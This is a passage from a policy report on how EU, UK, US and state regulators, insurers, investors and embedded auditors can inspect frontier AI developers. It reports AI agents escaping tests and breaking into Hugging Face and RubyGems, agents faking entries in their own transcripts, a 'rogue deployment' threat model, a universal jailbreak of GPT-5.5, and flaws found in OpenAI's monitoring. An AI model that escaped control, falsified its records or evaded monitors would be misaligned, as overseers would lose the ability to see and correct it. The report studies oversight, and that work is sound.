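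The Code does not list what "appropriate" access includes, and the answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Searching for a suppressed ability, for example, requires deeper access than counting refusals. The Commission's own regulation also requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but it specifies how far that access may go, and the Commission decides what is appropriate. Under the Code, the developer makes the first judgement about how much access to give evaluators it has chosen itself.

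A regulator can easily check compliance with the Code's figure of 20 business days, but it would find it much harder to show that API access was inappropriate for a particular test, at least until the Commission or a court has decided a first case.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, the Code exempts a developer from outside testing if it shows that it could not find a qualified evaluator or that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. The second exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. If those scores understate what the new model can do, the developer avoids the outside test that might have revealed the error.

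### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office moved quickly at first. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

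The July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents raised a harder legal question, because the models involved were still in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Four members of the European Parliament have argued that current rules leave out research, testing and development altogether.

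The Commission disagrees. It says that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and Regnier has said that the law covers the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That reading is more useful for safety, but no court has ruled on it. It also leaves a gap, because a regulator that can act on a test only after it has gone wrong cannot prevent the first accident.

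On September 11, Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers work better on a model already on sale than on one still in a laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another.

The Commission also struggled to learn what had happened. OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that her officials had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.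 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

Her last remark matters most, because even with a stronger power to demand documents, the Commission could not obtain a record that a company never made. It would have to require better monitoring before asking for the records.

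By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" on these incidents. The Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or an evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests may have changed companies' behaviour in ways that outsiders cannot see. Regnier says the requests have already forced developers to hand over information but has declined to give details.

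### Access by consent in the UK and the US

AISI has no comparable powers, but it has seen far more. Developers gave it two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 with its safeguards, and Astra before release. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers while keeping the risk of leaks low. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI, which has a proven record. If he is right, government institutes get access because they test well, and that access improves their testing, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

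The dispute over GPT-5.5 shows the limit of this arrangement. In April 2026, OpenAI made the model generally available, relying on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using its hacking capabilities. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. AISI could not run the tests needed to check this claim. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe.

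Hashim accepted that the repaired safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. He objected that a company can release a model before the government's testers have finished, and has no duty to heed their findings. The voluntary system was still useful here, because AISI found a real flaw and the public heard about it. But AISI had tested a version that customers would never use. A government that could delay the release by even a few days could have had the final version tested with existing methods.

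The case also complicates the idea that safeguards are easier to inspect than capabilities. An inspector has time to check a guarded door or an access log, but a software filter can change overnight, and testing it requires the same kind of open-ended search as testing the model.

The American counterpart of AISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release by agreement with developers. Access to models within the US government has been uneven. In April, Transformer cited reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, had no access. The White House considered an order requiring the government to vet models before release, but in September it chose a voluntary agreement.

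President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is not legally enforceable. In November, OpenAI cited the Accord when it named four outside assessors and promised them deep access to its systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI chose the assessors and the subjects they will study. It has promised public reports, so the government may learn little more than the public does.

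| Body | What it has seen | On whose terms | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Written answers and incident reports | The law's | Documents, access to models, changes to how a company sells a model |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 and Astra, in undisclosed configurations | Apparently by agreement with the developers | Nothing under Article 92, which gives the power to the Commission and its AI Office |
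| UK AISI | Models before release, and some safeguards | The developers' | Nothing |
| US CAISI | Models before release | The developers' | Nothing |
| White House, under the Accord | Whatever companies and their assessors report | The signatories' | Nothing legally |

### What state laws bring into view

American states have mostly required developers to publish or file documents, and have not claimed a right to test models. Some of their bills would instead create or supervise private auditors.

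| Measure | What it makes visible | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Large developers' safety frameworks, a report with each new frontier model, summaries of risks from internal deployment, serious incidents | The public sees the frameworks and model reports; a state emergency office receives the rest |
| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Safety protocols and serious incidents | The public and state officials |
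| California SB 813, as first proposed | Certificates from private bodies that the state would license to assess developers | The private bodies directly, the state through their reports |
| California AB 1405, a bill | The identity of AI auditors, through a state register, and complaints about them | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 | The findings of annual audits, from 2028 | The auditors first |

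SB 53 makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. Once a company publishes its framework, an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor can compare it with what the company did, and the law protects whistleblowers. But the company writes the framework and runs the tests, so the state learns only what the company found and how it tested.

What companies must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably have to qualify under the second category,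 and lawyers could argue either way. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but the near misses that give the earliest warning can then go unreported.

Audits could supply an independent check that disclosure lacks. Transformer reported in April that AVERI, which researches and promotes frontier AI audits, had endorsed another Illinois proposal, HB 4705/SB 3261. The proposal would build on SB 53 and the RAISE Act by adding checks that companies follow their own safety policies. An auditor could establish from files and interviews that a company had skipped a test it had promised. To find that the test was too weak, the auditor would have to judge or repeat the elicitation.

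Congress could override much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte said in April 2026 that he was close to releasing a comprehensive federal AI bill, hundreds of pages long, that would displace state laws. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it because it lacked safety requirements he considered critical, and Senator Marsha Blackburn planned to push her own bill in the autumn. States had already resisted an earlier attempt, when 36 state attorneys general opposed a clause in a defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). A federal law that displaced the state rules without adding its own disclosure duty would leave American officials with less information than they have now.

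### What investigators learn after an incident

A government can use general laws to investigate a developer after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena the same day.

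On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by the whole community. These claims did not require him to show that any model had crossed a capability threshold. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

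According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents. Some of the gap may come from how each side defines an incident.

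Bonta got much less from the subpoena than he wanted. He complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major developer has found. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on either account.

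A lawsuit can go further than a subpoena because a judge can order a reluctant company to produce internal documents and its staff to testify. It can also make facts public. Newspapers got the figure of 80 incidents from a court filing, whereas the answers the European Commission received remain confidential. Evidence a judge has accepted also meets contract theory's requirement that a fact be verifiable and not merely observable.

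However, litigation is slow, and it reveals little about what the next model will be able to do. It can establish what a model did, which is good evidence of something that model can do. The direct penalties are also small. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for court-ordered changes to its practices, both of which would worry the company far more than the fines.

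### Staff, secrecy and jurisdiction

The AI Office needs enough staff to use its legal powers. It has about 125 employees, and The Next Web reported that it began enforcement with a team of 36. These staff have to read the answers to more than 30 information requests, follow several incident investigations and prepare to test models that METR and AISI find difficult to evaluate. Some of the Office's officials think it is understaffed. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Outside experts could make up for part of the shortage, although independence rules limit who is eligible.

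Staffing can also be a political problem. The US government reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind during the hiring process. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill needs leaders whom both developers and the government trust.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may require classified facts to write the questions and mark the answers, which would rule out skilled evaluators without security clearance. Intelligence partners also share more with one another than with outsiders. OpenAI reportedly briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on an earlier hacking model. The EU is not a member, and its member states keep responsibility for their own national security. The Commission's experts must protect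 what they see, but a promise of confidentiality under EU law may not satisfy a US official deciding whether a model can leave the country.

The model is also a target for theft. In May, when a journalist asked how the Commission would guard a hacking model, Regnier gave no specifics. If a developer hands its weights to a poorly protected agency, they could be stolen, creating the danger the test was meant to measure. Testing at the developer's premises would reduce this risk, but evaluators from Brussels would then need permission to work in another country.

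Governments can use their powers only over companies within their jurisdiction. California has jurisdiction over OpenAI because the company is based there, and the EU does because the company sells there. A company can weaken the EU's jurisdiction by not selling there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research group GovAI, examined 375 model releases from 2018 to May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The data end before the Act became enforceable, so they don't cover how developers will respond to a demand for model weights.

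Mythos was unusual because Anthropic was not selling it to the general public anywhere, so a threat to remove it from the European market meant little. The US government could block its export without any AI law, because export controls restrict who can receive a model and do not require its developer to prove what the model can do. In the summer of 2026, US permission was therefore more useful to a European regulator than the regulator's own law.

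## Can buyers, investors and insurers discipline what they cannot inspect?

Customers can punish a careless developer by refusing to buy, insurers by charging more or declining to provide cover, and investors by paying less for the shares. None of this requires a statute or a regulator, but each group has to be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Customers need to compare safeguards before they sign a contract. Insurers need to estimate how often each client will cause a loss and how large it will be, and investors need to know which company's profits are most at risk. All three depend on some signal of quality that a careless developer cannot easily fake.

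### When only the seller knows the quality

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* described the problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, based on average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average quality then falls, which lowers the price further.

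Suppose a model with strong safeguards costs its developer 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a customer, while one with weak safeguards costs 40 and is worth 50. The customer can't tell them apart. If half the models on sale have strong safeguards, the customer will pay at most 75, the average of 100 and 50. The careful developer would lose 5 on each sale, so it leaves the market or cuts its safeguards. Customers realise that only weak models are left and pay no more than 50. Nobody sells the better model, even though it costs 80 to supply and customers would pay up to 100 for it if they could identify it.

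If at least 60% of the models had strong safeguards, the average model would be worth at least 80 and careful developers could stay in the market. But any of those developers could then drop its safeguards, save 40 and still charge the same price.

A signal can prevent this if it costs a careless developer more than it brings in. In the example, passing for a careful developer is worth 50 to a careless one, because it raises the price from 50 to 100. A claim in a brochure costs almost nothing, so customers should ignore it. Suppose an audit costs 10, models with strong safeguards always pass, and weak ones pass 10% of the time. A careless developer would pay 10 for an expected gain of 5, so it doesn't apply for the audit. The audit works as long as weak models pass less than 20% of the time, which fits Holmstrom's finding that an imperfect signal still has value. But if one lenient auditor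 passes half the weak models, careless developers will go to that auditor, and customers will no longer be able to tell from the certificate which models have strong safeguards.

The example also assumes that customers want the safeguards. A company cares whether a model will leak its data or delete its files. It has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon, so it would pay too little for that safeguard even with perfect information. Insurers and investors will care about harm to strangers only if the developer has to pay for it, which depends on liability law.

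### How insurers have responded

Most insured AI risk is covered by policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by the broker Aon that the share is more than 90%. Insurers have not priced this risk, and many do not know how much of it they hold.

Some insurers are now excluding AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, published three optional clauses for general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that applies to the use, deployment or development of AI by any person or entity.

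Insurers have withdrawn less than these filings suggest. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked to use. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

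Cyber insurers have moved the other way and now explicitly cover AI-related security failures, but often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million programme that might pay $500,000 on an AI claim. Policies may also be written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so there was no break-in to trigger such a policy.

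A few insurers sell policies written for AI, including Munich Re, which covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

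Insurers have also begun to tie cover to technical standards, as they have done before. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI standards that might play this role. ISO 42001, an international management standard, requires companies to test reliability but sets no pass mark. AIUC-1 requires a system to pass outside tests every quarter. An insurer that relies on ISO 42001 therefore learns that a client has a testing process, but not how well the client's system performed. Trout works for the company that maintains AIUC-1, as the paper discloses, but anyone can check this difference in the published standards.

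### What underwriters use instead of capability evidence

To decide which risks to accept, insurance underwriters have traditionally relied on annual questionnaires and facts such as a client's revenue, sector and staff size. Trout and colleagues want them to add audits, attempts to break the system, and data on how much the client uses AI. Many AI insurance policies already rely on simulated tests of how often a system makes errors. These tests amount to audits, and insurers have reason to take them seriously because insurers will pay for the mistakes.

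These tests suit ordinary failures. An insurer can estimate how often a customer-service agent invents a refund policy by giving it a few thousand typical questions, but it would learn little that way about whether the underlying model could break into a defended network for a patient attacker. Trout and colleagues also think that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. Insurance can therefore push a developer to make its products reliable while having almost no effect on the abilities that capability thresholds cover.

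Questionnaires are also weak because the client knows more than the insurer, the reverse of Akerlof's problem. This leads to adverse selection. At a single price, companies with risky systems are keen to buy and careful ones feel overcharged. There are signs that underwriters misjudge their clients. Nearly half of those surveyed at the Lloyd's of London market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of different companies, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some of the gap may exist because insurers choose careful clients, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

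Insurers can detect some differences between AI models from outside. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, the results varied widely, even though the models were similar in ability and age. Trout and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences in safeguards. An insurer covering copyright claims could run the same test on every applicant and set premiums based on the results.

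### Losses that are rare, linked and new

An insurer with thousands of car accidents on file can predict next year's claims closely, but there is no such record of catastrophic AI losses. The formula for a run of failed tests also applies to years without a disaster. At 95% confidence, four years without a disaster are consistent with an annual probability as high as 53%, and ten such years with a probability as high as 26%. The models in use would also differ between the earlier and later years.

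Linked losses are hard to insure even when the insurer knows the odds. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million a year. Suppose instead that all 10,000 use the same model and that the only possible cause of loss is a fault in the model, which would hit them all at once. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. It needs access to $10 billion to honour its policies, and it has to charge for that.

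The real market resembles the second case, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses buy access to. An Aon executive has said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by one provider's error. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. Such an exclusion is sensible for the insurer, but it leaves customers without cover for the component they can least inspect.

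By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were setting accurate prices with very little data. Engineers who understood how a reactor fails could help them, but nobody can yet trace a language model's failures in the same way. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another and backed it with a mutual insurer that they own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could push AI developers into a similar arrangement. Companies that pay for one another's accidents have a strong reason to inspect one another, and the expertise to do it. But AI developers guard secrets from their rivals, so few would want a competitor's engineers examining their models.

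### What buyers and investors can see

| Source | What it reveals | Who outside the developer checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card (a developer's report on a model) | The developer's own tests, known misbehaviour and safeguards | Invited evaluators, for selected tests |
| Benchmark score | Performance with one set-up | ARC Prize and Epoch AI run some tests themselves, but developers run many others |
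| Certificate | That a company or system met a standard | An auditor, normally one the company hired |
| Share prospectus | Finances, control of the company and business risks | Accountants check the financial statements, and the securities regulator reviews the disclosures but does not test models |
| Credit rating | Ability to repay debt | A rating agency, normally paid by the borrower |

The law punishes false statements in a prospectus, so an investor has better reason to trust it than a marketing page. Anthropic's prospectus ran to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. SpaceX's had 38 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yet the safety warnings do little to help an investor compare companies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it could not guarantee that it would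 correctly identify capabilities that should be restricted. Every frontier developer could truthfully say the same, however careful or careless it is.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and closed 17% higher on their first day in November. Investors may have weighed the dangers and found them small compared with the growth in revenue, or they may have had no way to quantify the warnings. The share price cannot show which explanation is true.

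Investors also have little reason to price in the worst outcomes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic's technology killed everyone, its shares and its bonds would perform identically. Someone choosing between the two can therefore ignore that possibility. A smaller disaster, in which the company survives and pays damages, should affect their prices more.

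### Private regulators competing for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes requiring every AI developer to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators that can achieve them. These regulators would compete on price and method, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fail. A related proposal would license independent verification organisations to assess developers that volunteer, and give those that pass some legal protection. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind.

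The proposal addresses a weakness of public agencies. Private regulators could pay the salaries that skilled evaluators command and change their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. However, the government still has to measure outcomes to tell a good private regulator from a lax one. It could do so for fraud or wrong medical advice, which happen often enough to compare regulators' records, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because every regulator's record would be the same.

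Credit ratings show how outside assessment can fail. Investors used to pay agencies such as Moody's for their ratings, but from the early 1970s the companies issuing the bonds paid instead, and could favour whichever agency was most generous. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition did not protect investors either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in rating corporate bonds, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, which predicted defaults less well.

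Defenders of regulatory markets can fairly reply that a licensed AI regulator would answer to the government from the start, whereas the US securities regulator had little authority over credit rating agencies until a 2006 law. But AI verifiers would be harder to supervise in two respects. Bonds eventually default or pay out, so anyone can check old ratings against what happened, while a wrong judgement about a dangerous capability may never be discovered. And there are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one client could ruin a verifier.

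The supply of verifiers is already uneven. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the UK has more than 500 AI assurance firms, few if any of them accredited by the national body. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. A developer could therefore find a lenient auditor without anyone breaking a rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors and insurers should help fund public checks on the quality of audits, which would give the people who rely on a certificate some say over what it means.

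### Where markets have leverage

Large customers have the most direct power over AI developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither was tied to a long-term contract. Either could demand an audit and expect an answer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing power in the same way, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

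Developers also gain from assurance that outsiders trust. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, so a developer that could prove its systems safe would win sales. Companies that can prove safety have the most to gain from doing so, which is how a signal should work in Akerlof's market. Even a small specialist insurance policy also shows that an insurer with money at stake has examined the product.

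The 2026 incidents had some financial consequences. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares, but by the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. If safety worries caused the delay, they kept OpenAI out of the public market when its main rival was preparing to enter it. Anthropic warned its investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. That risk gives developers a reason to police one another, although each also bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

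Customers seem to have reacted less. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic still struggled in those months relative to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the break-in, mainly because of the quality of the two companies' models. This is one commentator's view, and many things affect sales, but we would expect the opposite if customers punished unsafe developers.

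Executives may respond more readily than customers, because some penalties would reach them personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that if a company reports a safety problem internally under the White House Accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse to cover the company's directors against lawsuits. Executives who expected this would have a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to avoid putting them in writing.

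## What have auditors been allowed to do inside the companies?

An outsider who relies on a company's documents will miss whatever its staff chose not to write down. Embedded evaluators work on a developer's premises and inside its systems, so they can question staff and read records that nobody prepared for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI has since agreed terms with four organisations that give them much less access, although they will see things that outside testers normally do not.

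### METR's study of four companies

METR looked inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models at the time and read the raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR private information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. Because the study covers a period of time and isn't tied to a product release, METR can repeat it, and it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

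METR sorted its evidence into means (the harm agents were capable of), motive (their propensity to do it) and opportunity (how far the company's safeguards left them able to). It concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive determined efforts to stop it. It expected agents to get substantially better at this within months.

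The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the study without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of four companies whether a fifth took part and withdrew. A company could also have read METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay. If a company had left because of what it read, the public report would have covered only the companies with more favorable findings.

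Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not flag every removal in the report.

METR says that it depends on good relations with developers and that this affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though insurers, customers and investors need such comparisons most. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it softened them.

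### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July. OpenAI asked them back in early August to clarify how it had compiled the data, and again in mid-August to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

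OpenAI chose the scope of the investigation, which was limited to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators did not see in advance or check.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. For three people to read everything in six days, each would have had to read about 70 transcripts and nearly 4,000 messages and files a day. They probably also worked between visits, but they received the fuller set of transcripts only about ten days before they published.

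So they gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt later said, as quoted in Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Evaluators will face this problem wherever developers run agents in large numbers, and even a regulator allowed to read every transcript would need a reliable way to do so.

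The records were not entirely reliable either. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. The investigators also misread some evidence. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had kept to the two days originally planned, they might well have published the mistake.

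OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to the public report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

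In the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the exercise ran from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

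OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, though they expected more openness in future. The public knows that outsiders found a flaw but has only the company's word that it has been fixed, much as it did after AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

### What the September promise meant

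On September 12, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Two weeks later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why ordinary pre-release tests were not enough. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Many risks also come from the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, and an evaluator cannot learn about those by querying the model.

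Nobody had defined "employee-like". Employees of the same company don't all see the same things, so the term has to specify which employee it means. An October proposal from METR, quoted in Mother Jones, said that outsiders who run experiments should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

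Apollo asks for all the relevant data, logs and documents, including anything unfavourable a developer would like to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, explains why outsiders might want the training data too. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider would need to see that data to tell whether the developer trained the model to pass the test.

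### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had worked with the company before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools. The table lists the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
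| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | What do a model's internals show while it is in training? |
| Duration | Six people for four months | A first phase on one training run, with a separate review of monitoring agreed in preliminary form | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
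| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, with at least one internal-only model | Models during training |
| Staff interviews | Employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo may suggest names | Not stated | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Not stated |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
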